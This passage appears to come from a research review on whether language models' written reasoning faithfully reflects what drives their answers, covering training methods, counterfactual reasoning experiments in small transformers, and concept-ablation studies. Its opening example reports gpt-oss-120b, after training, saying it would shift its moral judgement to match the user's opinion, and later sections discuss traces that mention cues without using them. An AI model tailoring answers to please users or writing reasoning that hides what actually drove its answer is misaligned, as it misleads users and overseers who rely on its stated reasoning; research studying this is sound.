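In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave reasons that didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

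The main measure combines how often the simulator detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On general knowledge questions, this score rose by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

Learning from rewritten traces worked better than reward alone. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reward alone took more than ten. On cues absent from training, it scored 81%, compared with about 67% for reward alone. In the program puzzles, reward transferred better than copying. The result may have reversed here because the model copied corrected versions of its own traces.

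The improvement was mostly limited to cues that favoured an answer. For cues against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. On the related questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of the four datasets this came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. The method also usually lowered accuracy on the original questions by a point or two.

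Unlike an ordinary score, this training signal includes how the model would have answered a changed question, because the model answers that question too. But this information is about the model's own behaviour, and Hase and Potts didn't test whether the model got better at counterfactual questions about the world. A trace that helps a reader predict an answer also may not have produced it, since a model could learn to mention a cue without using that statement to reach its answer.

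Other methods are meant to make the answer depend on the written reasoning. Paul and colleagues trained a small model to give a different answer when it received different reasoning. On a dataset absent from its training, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.4% in one comparison and from 53.2% to 56.2% in another. *CASE* (2026) combines training on altered reasoning with masking when the model answers, to prevent the model from skipping the reasoning and going straight from the instruction to the answer.

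### Inferring hidden noise without writing anything

A network can also carry out the steps of counterfactual reasoning without writing them out. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on number problems in which y = βx + u, where β is an unknown slope and u is random noise that differs for each pair of x and y. Given several pairs, the network had to predict what y would have been in a specified pair if x had been different.

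Suppose β is 3 and the chosen pair is x = 2, y = 7. The noise must have been 7 − 6 = 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 15 + 1 = 16. This requires abduction, since the answer depends on the noise in that pair. The network also has to estimate β from the other pairs, because β changes between prompts.

The solution can be written without u:

$$y^{\mathrm{CF}} = y_z + \beta\,(x^{\mathrm{CF}} - x_z)$$

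Here $x_z$ and $y_z$ are the chosen pair, and $x^{\mathrm{CF}}$ and $y^{\mathrm{CF}}$ are the imagined pair. Miller and colleagues prove that a broad class of counterfactual problems reduces in this way to copying values from the prompt and estimating a function. The proof requires that, for a given x, each y could have come from only one value of u. The program puzzles often fail this condition because several values of r can fit the same output.

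A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, came close to the best possible accuracy with enough examples in the prompt. Older recurrent networks also learned the task, but needed more examples. To find out which parts of the transformer mattered, Miller and colleagues trained versions with different designs:

- Without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the prompt, the network did no better than always guessing the average. This is unsurprising, since it couldn't use the earlier pairs.
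- With eight attention units in total, networks generally made smaller errors when the units were spread over more layers. This fits the idea that the network copies values in one layer and combines them in a later one.
- Training on more varied values of the hidden quantities behind β and the noise reduced errors, including on test problems that drew these quantities from a different distribution.

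The researchers also tried simulated populations of predators and prey. The network had to infer the noise in a whole sequence and predict how the populations would have changed from a different starting point. All the network designs did this fairly well, and the transformer had no advantage.

These results show that abduction doesn't need written steps, so a language model with an unfaithful trace could still have inferred the hidden facts. But the networks learned from the correct counterfactual answers to huge numbers of similar problems, and human writing doesn't contain such a regular set of examples. The networks also handled only numbers, with a causal structure that stayed the same throughout training. To reason about an accident report, a model would have to work out from the text what the causes were and which facts to keep fixed.

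In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that a language model used both in its written reasoning and when answering directly, then removed them and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The drop varied widely between layers and was largest in the middle and later ones. A close match between the concepts used in the reasoning and in the direct answer didn't reliably mean that the shared concepts caused the answer.
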